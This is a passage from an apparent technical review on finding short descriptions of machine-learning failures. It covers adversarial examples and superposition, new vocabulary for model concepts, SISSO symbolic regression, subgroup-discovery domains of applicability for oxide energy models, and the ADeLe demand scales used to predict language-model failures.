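*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains the same results by how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. An attacker can then shift a target feature by making small changes to many features that overlap with it. If 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1 and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the target rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. On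 this account, an alteration looks like noise because it combines many unrelated features, even though each one might be easy to name. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis showed that more superposition makes a network more vulnerable, and that *adversarial training*, which includes altered inputs paired with correct outputs, reduces superposition. For a real image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and only with an indirect measure.

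*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tried to connect the two accounts. Elimadi gave a small artificial network 100 features, 70 of them 30 times weaker than the rest, and found that adversarial training made it drop exactly those 70. But he had defined non-robust features as weak ones, so the result may not carry over to real images. If it does, adversarial training could leave a network with features that are easier to name. However, it would also produce a different network, whose failures may differ from those the investigator set out to explain.

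Some failures may not involve features of the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points and checked whether an alteration that fooled the original also changed the copies' answers. Where it didn't, they call the failure a *bug* of one particular set of weights. A sizeable share of the successful attacks with very small alterations were bugs. Bugs are also fragile. When the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured images built to fool only the original, it gave the correct answer again for 86% of them, but it kept its wrong answer for 95% of ordinary adversarial images. Because bugs are so specific to one model, an investigator is unlikely to find a general property of photos that predicts them.

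### The case for new words

A property can also be visible but have no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines use different concepts, and argue that people need new words for the machines' concepts. They expect a new word to be short, to combine with other words, and to discourage people from assuming that they already know what it means. If a unit inside the classifier responds to snow, white sand and overexposed skies, calling it "snow" could mislead people into thinking it responds only to snow, which a made-up name would not do.

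Their best example is from chess, where Kim and other colleagues had earlier extracted concepts from AlphaZero that human players did not have, and taught them to four top grandmasters. This supports the premise that machines have concepts of their own, but also the optimistic view that people can learn them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines *Explanatory Optimism* as the principle that people can understand even concepts they do not share with a machine, given the right explanation and enough time and memory. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, though the description may be long and cumbersome. So the two sides disagree less about whether a description exists than about how long it has to be, and length is also what matters for a descriptor.

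Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) test this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added one new word at a time to a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and trained only the numbers that represent the word. The word came to stand for a kind of answer, such as a short or flattering one. They then asked the model to describe the word, used the description in its place, and measured how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples each one closed. On average over seven concepts, the new word closed 92% of the gap, a long description 83%, and the best single synonym 39%.

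The new word did better than the long description on average only because of one concept, frequent use of the word "like", where the new word closed 103% of the gap and the description closed 32%. On the other six concepts, descriptions averaged 92% and new words 90%. Long descriptions in ordinary language therefore did about as well as new words on those six, while single existing words mostly did badly. But people had chosen all seven concepts, so the test doesn't show how well a description would work for a concept that people lack.

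The same experiments give a reason to distrust familiar words, because people can agree on what a word means and still not guess its effect on a model. When the researchers asked the model for synonyms of the new word for a one-sentence answer, it gave "lack". They then asked it for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, responded in the same way.

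A new word must meet the same six requirements as any other candidate descriptor. People would have to learn it from examples and then apply it consistently to photos they had not seen. The chess players' success suggests that experts, at least, can do this for some unfamiliar concepts. It would not work for patterns too faint to see. The argument for new words is therefore strongest for properties that people can perceive but have never had a reason to name.

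### How many descriptors, and how many failures

Even with good words, a few descriptors may account for only some of the failures. Singla and colleagues use the term *error coverage* for the share of all errors that fall in a slice, which is different from coverage, the share of all inputs. The two are related:

error coverage = coverage × (error rate in the slice / error rate overall)

For the snow example, this gives 0.05 × 0.40/0.10, or 20%. The classifier's error rate in snow is four times its average, but 80% of its errors are on photos without snow. Removing every snowy photo would lower its error rate only from 10% to 8.4%.

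A broader slice contains more of the failures but usually separates them less well from the successes. Singla and colleagues found that a standard classifier missed 31% of all purses and 42% of purses on which one feature, apparently a buckle, was weak or absent. This slice contains 64% of the missed purses but, by the formula above, also 47% of all purses.

Adding tags to a description narrows it to photos on which the model fails more often. Rezaei and colleagues report 86% accuracy on photos of apes overall. On unseen photos, accuracy was between 69% and 73% for those with any one of the tags "hang", "branch" and "black", about 55% for those with any two, and 41% for those with all three. Each added tag also makes the group of matching photos smaller, so the investigator needs more groups to account for the same number of failures.

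The amount of data limits how many descriptors can be used. Ten yes-or-no descriptors divide the photos into 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty divide them into more than a million. If each combination needs about 60 cases for a usable estimate of its failure rate, 88,400 photos are enough for ten descriptors at most, even if the photos are spread evenly across the combinations. With enough descriptors, every failure would get its own description, but the result would be a list of failures with no predictive value.

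Failures have no short description in a given vocabulary if no rule from that vocabulary makes the message identifying them shorter than a plain list. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photos are failures. Telling someone who already has the photos which ones failed takes about 464 bits, the log₂ of the number of ways to choose 100 from 1,000. Now suppose that 50 of the photos are snowy and 20 of those failed. Listing the failures separately for snowy and other photos takes about 437 bits, a saving of 27. The message must also state the rule. Picking "snow" from 100 tags and giving the number of snowy failures takes about 12 bits, so the descriptor is worth having. A rule picked from the 4.1 million combinations takes about 28 bits to state, so it would lengthen the message if it separated the failures no better than snow does.

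Rezaei and colleagues could search every combination of up to four tags in less than five minutes. Such a search can rule out a short description that uses only those tags, but not one that uses a word missing from the list. If descriptions can take any form, no general procedure can find the shortest one. The failures might also have many small, unrelated causes, each easy to describe but too many to remember. In either case, a second neural network might still predict the failures well, which would give users a warning without telling them what to look for.

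## Searching for a short formula or rule

Once an investigator has candidate descriptors, a computer can search for a formula or rule that combines them to predict failure. A formula gives every input a number, such as an expected error, while a rule picks out a group of inputs by a few simple conditions. Materials scientists have well-developed methods for finding both. They have used rules to describe where learned models do well or badly, but formulas mainly to predict the properties of materials.

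### How SISSO builds a formula

SISSO, the search that produced the tolerance factor τ, stands for "sure independence screening and sparsifying operator". The screening reduces a huge number of candidate formulas to a manageable list, and the sparsifying operator picks the few that work best together. Ouyang and colleagues describe a procedure that amounts to these steps:

1. Choose the *primary features*, the measured quantities that might matter, such as the radii and ionisation energies of atoms.
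2. Combine them. The program adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides pairs of features, and takes powers, roots, logarithms and exponentials. It then does the same to the results, for up to three rounds, but skips combinations that make no physical sense, such as a length plus an energy.
3. Screen the candidates. The program calculates how strongly each one correlates with the target and keeps those at the top of the list. The very top one gives the best one-term model.
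4. Subtract that model's predictions from the target. What remains is the *residual*. The program screens all the candidates again, this time against the residual, and adds the best of them to the list.
5. Try every pair on the enlarged list, fit each pair to the original target, and keep the pair with the smallest error. For a three-term model, the program repeats the last two steps with the residual of the two-term model, and so on.

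A two-term model has the form c₀ + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the chosen candidates. The candidates contain no adjustable numbers, so the program fits only the three coefficients.

Screening against the residual matters because the top candidates in the first list may all carry the same information. If they are all versions of atomic size, a second one adds little to the first. A candidate that correlates only weakly with the target may still explain what size does not.

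The program also has to try every pair, because the best pair may not include the best single term. In a small example, Ghiringhelli and colleagues predict the energy difference between the rocksalt and zincblende structures from 46 candidates. Predicting zero for every compound gives a typical error of 0.445 electronvolts. The best single candidate is rp(A), the radius of the outer p orbital of atom A, with an error of 0.32. The best of all 1,035 pairs is rs(B)/rp(A) with (rs(B) − rp(B))/rp(A), where rs is the radius of the s orbital. That pair has an error of 0.15, and a method that kept rp(A) as its first term could not have found it.

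A realistic search has too many candidates to try every pair. Ouyang and colleagues started from 23 primary features and had 556 candidates after one round of combination, about 100,000 after two and about 100 billion after three. They screened these down to 500,000 for the search over pairs and 6,000 for triples, which still meant fitting tens of billions of models. *A high-performance and portable implementation of the SISSO method* (2025) points out that only the one-term result is certain to be the best in the whole space. For longer formulas, screening may have discarded a term that the best combination needs.

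### The formula for 82 compounds

Ouyang and colleagues tested SISSO on the 82 two-element compounds that Ghiringhelli and colleagues had used. The earlier group had screened its candidates by a different method, but SISSO picks the same descriptor when it starts from the same candidates. The two-term formula is

ΔE = 0.113 × (EA(B) − IP(B)) / rp(A)² + 1.542 × |rs(A) − rp(B)| / exp(rs(A)) − 0.137

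ΔE is the energy of the rocksalt structure minus that of zincblende, so a negative value means rocksalt is more stable. EA(B) is the energy atom B releases when it gains an electron, and IP(B) is the energy needed to remove one from it.

In a search of about 4,500 candidates, the one-term version of this formula had an error of 0.14 electronvolts on hidden compounds, the two-term version 0.11 and the three-term version 0.08. When SISSO searched 100 billion candidates, the error on hidden compounds was lowest with two terms. With more terms, most errors stayed small but the largest ones grew, which would be a serious fault in a formula meant to warn of failures.

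The choice of formula was fairly stable. When Ouyang and colleagues left out one compound at a time and repeated the whole search, they got the same one-term formula 79 times out of 82, the same two-term formula 73 times and the same three-term formula 58 times. They call this remarkable given the number of candidates, but a good deal of agreement is to be expected because any two searches shared all but two of the compounds.

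Errors in the features are a harder test. Ghiringhelli and colleagues multiplied all their primary features by random noise and looked for the original two-term descriptor. They recovered it in at least 82% of trials with 1% noise, but in at most 15% of trials with 5% noise. The predictions stayed almost as accurate, because the search found other formulas that did nearly as well. Ratings and automatic tags, which often have to serve as descriptors for a neural network, contain far more than 5% noise.

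### When several formulas fit

Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Descriptor Non-Uniqueness in Symbolic Regression*, measured how many formulas compete in one search. He used SISSO to predict the magnetic moments of 88 Heusler alloys (compounds with the formula X2YZ). Screening cut about 243 million candidates to 400. He then calculated the probability that each of the 79,800 possible pairs was the right one, assuming that one of them was.

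The pair SISSO chose was the most probable, but its probability was only 53%, and the top eight pairs were needed to reach 95%. The two most probable pairs share one term. Their other terms have a correlation of 0.94 across the alloys, although one equals the other multiplied by the number of valence electrons in Z. A chemist might explain the two formulas quite differently, but 88 alloys are too few to choose between them.

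Adding a third term reduced the error on the alloys used for fitting from 0.515 to 0.412 Bohr magnetons per formula unit, but raised the error on held-out alloys from 0.606 to 0.743. These figures come from a single division of the data into five parts, and one part accounts for much of the rise, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

A formula can therefore predict failures well even though its exact form is partly an accident. The variables that recur across the leading formulas are probably better evidence of a cause than the algebra of the top-ranked one.

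### A model's error as the target

SISSO's target does not have to be a property of a material, so an investigator could use a black-box predictor's errors on the search set as the target, with primary features that describe the inputs.

The investigator would have to choose whether to predict the signed error, f(x) − y, or the absolute error, |f(x) − y|. Suppose a model is 5 units too high on half of the large crystals and 5 units too low on the rest. The signed error for large crystals averages zero, so crystal size would not help predict it, but crystal size would predict the absolute error very well. A formula for the signed error is more useful where one exists, because subtracting it from the model's prediction corrects the model. But training already removes many simple patterns in the signed error, at least for features the model can use, so a formula for the absolute error seems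 more realistic.

If failure is recorded as yes or no, SISSO can look for terms that separate the two classes. Ouyang and colleagues used this version to tell metals from nonmetals, and a two-term descriptor classified 296 of 299 compounds correctly. The method draws the smallest convex region around each class and chooses terms that minimise the number of compounds where the regions overlap. It may not suit failures, since they could lie in several separate clusters with successes in between.

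A search for descriptors of a model's failures may do poorly because the candidates lack the right property. In the same experiment, which used 217 compounds of five structural types, the first set of primary features left seven compounds in the overlap between classes. Adding the number of neighbours around each atom let SISSO separate the classes perfectly.

No one appears to have published a SISSO formula for the errors of a learned model. The nearest cases concern approximations in physics. In quantum-mechanical calculations, physicists describe electrons with a limited set of mathematical functions, and a larger set gives a more exact energy but takes more computation. *An exciting approach to theoretical spectroscopy* (2026) describes a SISSO model that predicts the difference between the energy from a given set and the energy from a complete one. The model was fitted to the logarithms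 of the errors, which vary widely in size, and can be used to choose how large a set to use for a desired accuracy. *Asymptotics-guided learning and symbolic regression for dispersive resonances* (2026) uses another program, PySR, to find a readable correction to an approximate formula.

Errors in both cases are easier to explain than a neural network's. The physicists know what their approximation leaves out, so they have good reason to expect a regular error and some idea of which quantities control it. A learned model's error on an input may depend on which examples were in its training set, and no formula made from properties of the input alone can capture that.

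### Rules and their impact

Subgroup discovery looks for regions where the errors are unusual, rather than trying to predict every error. Each region is defined by a rule, which consists of a few conditions joined by "and", such as "at least 50 atoms and no angle above 99°". Each condition compares one feature with one threshold, so anyone can check by hand whether an input meets it. *Knowledge-Augmented Explainable and Interpretable Learning for Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) attributes the readability of these rules to this simple structure. The search can target regions of high error, called error slices, or regions of low error, called domains of applicability.

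Sutton and colleagues looked for low errors. They scored each rule by its impact:

impact = coverage × (average error on all inputs − average error inside the rule)

Suppose the average error is 10. A rule that covers 5% of inputs, with an average error of 2, has an impact of 0.05 × (10 − 2) = 0.4. A rule that covers half of the inputs, with an average error of 6, has an impact of 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2. The broader rule has the higher impact even though its average error is three times as high. Sutton and colleagues want broad rules partly because they are more likely to contain useful materials, and partly because an average over many inputs is less likely to be low by chance. A rule that covers every input has an impact of zero, because its average error equals the overall average.

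There are too many possible rules to score one by one, so Sutton and colleagues used a *branch-and-bound* search, which discards whole families of rules at once. A rule's impact can also be calculated by subtracting the error of each input it selects from the overall average error, adding up the results, and dividing by the number of all inputs. Suppose there are ten inputs with an average error of 10, and the rule "at least 50 atoms" selects four of them, with errors of 2, 4, 15 and 20. Adding conditions to this rule can only remove inputs. At best, they would remove the 15 and the 20 and keep the others, giving an impact of (8 + 6)/10, or 1.4. If the search has already found a rule with an impact of 1.5, it can drop "at least 50 atoms" and every rule that extends it. The search therefore finds the best rule that the available thresholds allow without scoring every rule. The thresholds came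 from grouping each feature's values into five clusters, so a threshold such as 3.87 does not mark an exact physical boundary.

They also use artificial data to show what a domain can mean. The true answer is a curve in one feature, x₁, plus random noise that grows with a second feature, x₂. A straight-line model has a domain of −0.3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.3, where the curve is nearly straight. Two more flexible models have different domains, but both exclude values of x₂ above 0.1, where the noise is too large for any model to predict the answer. So the limit on x₁ reveals a weakness of the straight-line model, while the upper limit on x₂ mostly reflects noise in the data. An investigator who studied only one of the flexible models could easily mistake the effect of that noise for a weakness of the model.

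### Three models of the same oxides

The real data were 3,000 oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium from a public competition. Some oxides of this kind both conduct electricity and let light through, which makes them useful in screens and solar cells. The models had to predict each crystal's formation energy, a measure of its stability. Sutton and colleagues compared three models that use the same kind of regression but describe the crystal in different ways:

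- MBTR (many-body tensor representation) counts the atoms of each element and makes histograms of the inverse distances between pairs of atoms.
- SOAP (smooth overlap of atomic positions) describes how densely other atoms surround each atom, out to a cut-off radius of 10 ångström.
- The *n*-gram model, which won the competition, counts chains of up to four bonded atoms.

After training on 2,400 crystals, the models had similar average errors on the other 600, at 14.2, 14.1 and 14.7 millielectronvolts (meV) per cation, or positive ion.

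The descriptions that the models use contain between 472 and 1,400 numbers, too many to turn into a readable rule, so the researchers drew up a separate list of simple features for the search. Some describe the unit cell, the box of atoms that repeats throughout the crystal. These are its edge lengths (*a* is the longest, *b* the middle one and *c* the shortest), the angles between the edges, its volume per atom and its number of atoms. Other features give the proportions of the three metals and the average distances between neighbouring atoms.

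The researchers split the 600 test crystals into six groups of 100. They searched for a rule on five of the groups, measured its error on the sixth, and repeated this until each group had served as held-out data. For each model they kept the rule that came up most often, which was in four of the six searches for MBTR and SOAP and five for the *n*-gram model:

| Model | Domain of applicability |
|---|---|
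| MBTR | At least 50 atoms in the cell, and γ (the angle between *a* and *b*) at most 98.83°, and an average aluminium–oxygen distance of at most 2.06 Å |
| SOAP | *a*/*c* at most 3.87, and γ below 90.35°, and β (the angle between *a* and *c*) at least 88.68° |
| *n*-gram | *b* at least 5.59 Å, and γ below 90.35°, and average distances of at most 2.06 Å for aluminium–oxygen and 2.07 Å for gallium–oxygen |

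The next table gives the results, including those of a fourth model that knew only which elements a crystal contained. The errors are in meV per cation. Those inside the domain are averages over held-out groups, and those outside follow from the other figures:

| Model | Error, all test crystals | Coverage | Error inside | Error outside (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBTR | 14.2 | 44% | 7.6 | 19 |
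| SOAP | 14.1 | 78% | 11.7 | 23 |
| *n*-gram | 14.7 | 52% | 10.2 | 20 |
| Elements only | 65.5 | 85% | 60.2 | 96 |

For MBTR, the average error outside the domain is (14.2 − 0.44 × 7.6)/0.56, or about 19. This is about two and a half times the error inside the domain, so the overall average of 14.2 describes neither part well.

Very large errors matter most for the models' intended use, finding the most stable of several possible structures. The two most stable structures of a given composition differ by about 50 meV per cation on average, so an error of more than half that, 24.9 meV, could plausibly put them in the wrong order. Over the whole test set, 12.8% of MBTR's errors were that large, but inside its domain only 1.7% were. The share fell less for SOAP, from 13.3% to 9.0%, and for the *n*-gram model, from 16.2% to 10.8%, so only MBTR has a domain where errors of this size are rare.

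These results may make the rules look slightly more accurate than they are. Each of the 600 crystals was used in most of the searches. The researchers chose each final rule by a vote among the searches, then averaged its error over only the searches that had produced it. Testing the rules on crystals not used in any search would have been stricter.

#### Relative and absolute error

The tables report absolute errors, but the search minimised relative error, so crystals with energies near zero had a large influence on the rules. There may therefore be rules with a lower absolute error than the published ones. Sutton and colleagues chose relative error because it correlates less with the energy than absolute error does, and they wanted domains that contain a representative range of energies and emphasise the differences between the models.

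A rule might also select crystals that are easy for any model because their energies are similar. The researchers checked this with R, defined as 1 minus the ratio of the model's average error to the average distance of the energies from their median. For MBTR, R rose from 0.83 to 0.88 inside its domain. If R had stayed at 0.83, the narrower range of energies alone would have lowered the error from 14.2 to about 11, so roughly half of MBTR's improvement seems to come from better prediction. For SOAP, R rose only from 0.84 to 0.85, and much of its smaller improvement may come from the narrower range.

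The rules differ between models, but the crystals they select overlap substantially. For each pair of models, Sutton and colleagues divided the number of crystals in both domains by the number in at least one, and got values between 0.57 and 0.66. A large part of each domain may therefore consist of crystals that are easy for all three models, so a search for one model's particular weakness should focus on the conditions that appear only in that model's rule.

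### Changing the cut-off radius

One such condition is SOAP's limit on *a*/*c*, which excludes long, thin unit cells. Sutton and colleagues suspected that the cut-off radius was the reason. SOAP describes each atom's surroundings only out to 10 ångström, but the longest unit cells in the data measure about 24 ångström, so SOAP might represent long, thin cells badly.

They tested this by rebuilding the model with larger radii and repeating the search:

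| Cut-off radius | Rule |
|---|---|
| 10 Å | *a*/*c* ≤ 3.87, γ < 90.35° and β ≥ 88.68° |
| 20 Å | *a*/*c* ≤ 3.89 and γ ≤ 90.35° |
| 30 Å | *c* ≥ 4.05 Å and γ ≤ 90.35° |

The condition on *a*/*c* hardly changed at 20 ångström, which is still shorter than the longest cells, but it disappeared at 30, which is longer than any of them. This is the strongest evidence in the study that a rule can reveal something about how a model works. A correlation between cell shape and error could have many causes, such as a shortage of long cells in the training data. But here the researchers kept the training data the same and changed the one part of the model that they thought caused the errors.

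The result still leaves some doubt about the explanation. The rule found at 30 ångström includes a new condition that the shortest edge must measure at least 4.05. Cells with a very short edge tend to have a high *a*/*c*, so the model may still have had some trouble predicting thin cells. The main text also doesn't give the errors of the two new models, which would show whether long cells became easier to predict. And since the original rule came out best in only four of six searches, a condition could disappear partly by chance. Comparing the error on cells with *a*/*c* above 3.87 at each radius would have tested the explanation more directly.

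The other rules have not been tested this way. Sutton and colleagues attribute MBTR's condition on the number of atoms to its histograms, which they did not adjust for the size of the cell. That makes sense, but someone would have to adjust the histograms and see whether the condition goes away to confirm it.

### A model without a useful domain

The search always returns a rule, even when there is little to find, as the fourth model shows. This model's input included the elements in a crystal and their proportions, but not how the atoms were arranged, and the same elements can form many structures with different energies. The rule covered 85% of the crystals. Restricting the model to these crystals lowered the error only from 65.5 to 60.2, which is less than the variation between held-out groups (a standard deviation of 7.8). Predicting the median energy for each composition would have given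 an error of 32.6, so the model was poor even inside its domain.

Finding a good domain also does not mean the model should train only on the crystals inside it. When Sutton and colleagues tried this with the other three models, the test error fell by 1.5 meV for MBTR and 1.0 meV for SOAP, but rose by 0.1 meV for the *n*-gram model. Crystals outside the domain are harder to predict on average, but training on them can still improve predictions inside it.

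### Accepting and refusing inputs

The simplest use of a domain is to decide which predictions to trust. A crystal with 80 atoms in its cell, a γ of 90° and an average aluminium–oxygen distance of 1.95 ångström meets all three of MBTR's conditions, so a researcher could accept the prediction. If the cell had 40 atoms, the researcher would instead run a slower but more reliable quantum-mechanical calculation.

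MBTR's domain contains 44% of the crystals. If an error above 24.9 meV counts as a failure, the figures above imply that the domain contains only 0.44 × 1.7/12.8, or about 6%, of the failures. Rejecting every crystal outside the domain would therefore avoid 94% of the failures, but it would also discard about half of the accurate predictions. The AUROC of a yes-or-no warning is the average of the share of failures that get a warning and the share of successes that don't, which here is (0.94 + 0.50)/2, or 0.72. SOAP's rule would discard only 18% of its accurate predictions but avoid just 47% of its failures, for an AUROC of about 0.65. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a failure does compared with the effort of an extra calculation.

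People who search for new materials can choose which candidates to examine, so they can use a rule with simple limits to generate new crystals that lie inside the domain. Someone who runs a public service can't choose the inputs, and can only refuse the risky ones or send them elsewhere.

A domain is also valid only for the kind of input in the search set. An iron oxide might satisfy most of these conditions, but all 3,000 crystals were oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium, so the low error inside the domain is not evidence that the model is accurate on iron oxides.

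Many chemical regulators use models that predict a molecule's toxicity or other properties from its structure. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for judging such models. One calls for a defined domain of applicability, and another calls for an explanation of the mechanism, but only "if possible". Under these principles, a regulator can use a model that nobody fully understands if its makers state where it applies.

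The domain can also be defined by a numerical score instead of a readable rule. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) gives each input a score and compares it with a cut-off. Experts can set the cut-off by labeling materials as chemically similar or dissimilar to the training data, but this takes a lot of knowledge and is not always feasible. Setting it from statistics of the trained model is more practical. The paper reports that the method removes a substantial share of unreliable predictions but is not perfect. Such a score can follow a boundary of any shape, but unlike a rule, it doesn't show users what is wrong with a rejected input.

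Rules can also describe models that sort inputs into two classes. *SubROC* (2025) uses subgroup discovery to find groups on which such a classifier ranks inputs exceptionally well or badly.

### How simple formulas extrapolate

A failure model will often be applied to inputs unlike those in the search set, where a short formula might do worse than a flexible black box. Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of model on nine datasets, though the models predicted ordinary properties, not another model's errors. The datasets included the melting points of compounds, the weights of fish and the formation energies of transparent conductors.

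For each dataset, they built 500,000 candidate features. To build each one, they picked two to five existing features at random, raised them to various powers or took their logarithms, and multiplied the results together. They kept the candidate that correlated best with the target on a separate validation set and fitted a straight line to it. For the heat capacity of organic molecules, for example, one of the best features was the square root of the molecule's zero-point vibrational energy divided by the cube root of a rotational constant. The black boxes were a neural network and a random forest (an average of many decision trees), both of which used all the original features.

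To test interpolation, the researchers held out random examples. To test extrapolation, they grouped the examples into clusters and held out whole clusters. They divided each model's typical error by the standard deviation of the true values, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is about as good as always guessing the average:

| Test | Straight line on one feature | Black boxes | Tests won by black boxes |
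|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 87% |
| Extrapolation | 0.81 | 0.77 | 60% |

Muckley and colleagues conclude that people often overstate the tradeoff between accuracy and readability, especially in extrapolation. The accuracy gap almost closed there, but mainly because the black boxes got much worse. With errors of 0.81 and 0.77, neither type of model was much better than guessing the average. Results varied widely between datasets. The straight line nearly always extrapolated better than the black boxes for fish weight and heat capacity, where its single feature correlated very strongly with the target. For the formation energies of the transparent conductors, its interpolation error was roughly twice theirs.

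The comparison also favours the straight line in two ways. First, the researchers left the black boxes at their default settings because, they argued, tuning tends to improve interpolation at the expense of extrapolation. Second, in the extrapolation tests, they chose the straight line's feature using a validation set of clusters outside the training data, so the feature was already known to work on new clusters. The black boxes that used only the original features lacked this advantage.

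## Rating tasks on human-written scales to predict failure

To search for a formula or rule, researchers need features to combine. A crystal has edge lengths, angles and ionic radii, but a question for a language model has few measurable properties related to its difficulty. Some researchers therefore write scales for rating a task's demands, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge, and test whether the ratings predict which tasks a model will fail.

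### The ADeLe scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 such scales for the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They named their set of rated questions the ADeLe battery, for "annotated demand levels". In 2026 they published the work in *Nature* under the same title, with a long supplement of further tests.

| Group | What the scales measure |
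|---|---|
| Elemental abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and does not know; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied, formal, natural and social sciences; everyday knowledge |
| Extraneous (2, plus unguessability) | Atypicality; volume; unguessability |

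The rubric for each of the 18 scales describes six levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), and gives three example tasks for each level. A puzzle about which conclusions follow from four premises might be level 4 on logical reasoning and level 0 on understanding other minds.

The extraneous measures cover things that make a question harder or easier without changing the thinking it requires. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks or on the internet, where a model could have memorised it. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Putting ten easy additions into one question increases its volume but not its demand for quantitative reasoning. If all ten answers must be right, a model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would get the whole question right only about 60% of the time. Unguessability, the only measure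 that runs from 0 to 100, is the percentage chance that a random guess is wrong, so a question with four options scores 75.

Zhou and colleagues wanted each level to mean about the same difficulty on every scale. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 should be able to meet a demand of level 2, one in 100 a demand of level 3, and one in 1,000 a demand of level 4. However, they set the levels by judgement, with some help from education statistics, and did not check these proportions by giving the questions to large samples of people.

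The battery contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues began with nearly 22,000 and removed some, including those that the language model GPT-4o marked as clearly subjective, ambiguous or wrongly answered in the benchmark. This filter probably removed some good questions. A researcher who checked 50 of the questions marked as wrongly answered agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and could not tell for the other 62%.

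### How reliable the ratings are

GPT-4o also did the rating. It read one rubric and one question at a time, reasoned in writing and then gave a level, producing 289,944 ratings in total. To check these ratings, five people rated 50 questions on each scale, with three of them rating each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote.

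Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with r_WG, which is 1 minus the ratio of the ratings' variance to the variance expected from random ratings. For six levels, the random variance is 2.92. Two raters who differ by one level have a variance of 0.5, so their r_WG is 1 − 0.5/2.92, or 0.83. The human raters averaged 0.83 before their discussion, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against the ratings they settled on. By this formula, 0.86 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.9 levels, and 0.7, the usual threshold for good agreement, corresponds to about 1.3 levels.

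An error of nearly one level is substantial on a scale with only six levels. All five people also co-wrote the study, so they knew the rubrics better than most readers would. Outsiders might agree less, which matters if descriptors are meant for anyone to apply.

The choice of language model as rater makes little difference, at least among large models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, agreement with people fell to 0.83 and the ratings predicted failures about as well. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, agreement fell to 0.74 and the predictions were somewhat worse. Among the models Zhou and colleagues studied, GPT-4o's failures were the most predictable, whether GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions. This suggests that GPT-4o's predictability did not arise simply because it rated questions as demanding when it could not answer them itself.

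### From ratings to abilities

Zhou and colleagues next gave the questions to a model and plotted its success rate at each level of a scale. They call this plot a *characteristic curve*. They fitted a falling S-shaped (logistic) curve to the points and defined the model's ability as roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences, so it should answer more than half of level 3 questions correctly and fewer than half of level 5 questions.

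A model's ability depends less on the choice of questions than its average score does. Llama answered 62% of the questions on this curve correctly. Adding 500 copies of every level 5 question would lower its average to below 40%, but would not change its success rate at any level or its ability.

The preprint illustrates how abilities explain failures with an invented model and question:

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
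|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability minus demand | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The model falls two levels short on the second scale but has more than enough ability on the other three. Zhou and colleagues would predict failure and give the second ability as the reason.

Questions make many demands at once, which complicates drawing a curve for one scale. A medical question might be level 2 on identifying relevant information but level 5 on applied science, so a failure on it would be weak evidence about the first ability. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a question for a scale only if no other demand is rated higher, which would exclude the medical question from the curve for identifying relevant information.

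This rule still lets the other demands rise along with the one on the curve. Suppose that only the demand for knowledge makes a model fail. Questions at level 2 of the attention curve have knowledge demands of at most 2, while those at level 5 can have knowledge demands of up to 5. The model's success rate could then drop along the attention curve even though the demand for attention has no effect on it.

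Estimates of high ability also depend on an assumed success rate of zero at level 20. Zhou and colleagues added this artificial data point because the strongest models still answered many level 5 questions correctly, and they gave it half of the total weight in the fit. Some abilities came out above 5, the highest level the raters could assign.

### Predicting success on new questions

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to predict success on individual questions from each question's 19 ratings, without using the model's abilities. They compared it with two predictors that used only the question's text. One was a random forest given an embedding of the text, and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned for the same task.

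They tested the predictors on random held-out questions, on whole tasks that they had kept out of training, and on whole benchmarks that they had kept out. These are the average AUROCs for 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models:

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest on 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Further-trained Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
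| Forest on embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predict failure no better than the trained Llama model, but a forest that uses them trains in four seconds for each model, while the Llama predictor takes 300 hours on a GPU. The ratings do better on new benchmarks, where a forest trained on embeddings does slightly worse than guessing. The embeddings forest had probably learned to recognise which benchmark a question came from and how hard that benchmark was. Ratings carry over better because a level 4 demand for logical reasoning is supposed to mean the same thing on every benchmark.

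The probabilities predicted from the ratings were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, the forest's predicted chance of success differed from the actual success rate by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama predictor.

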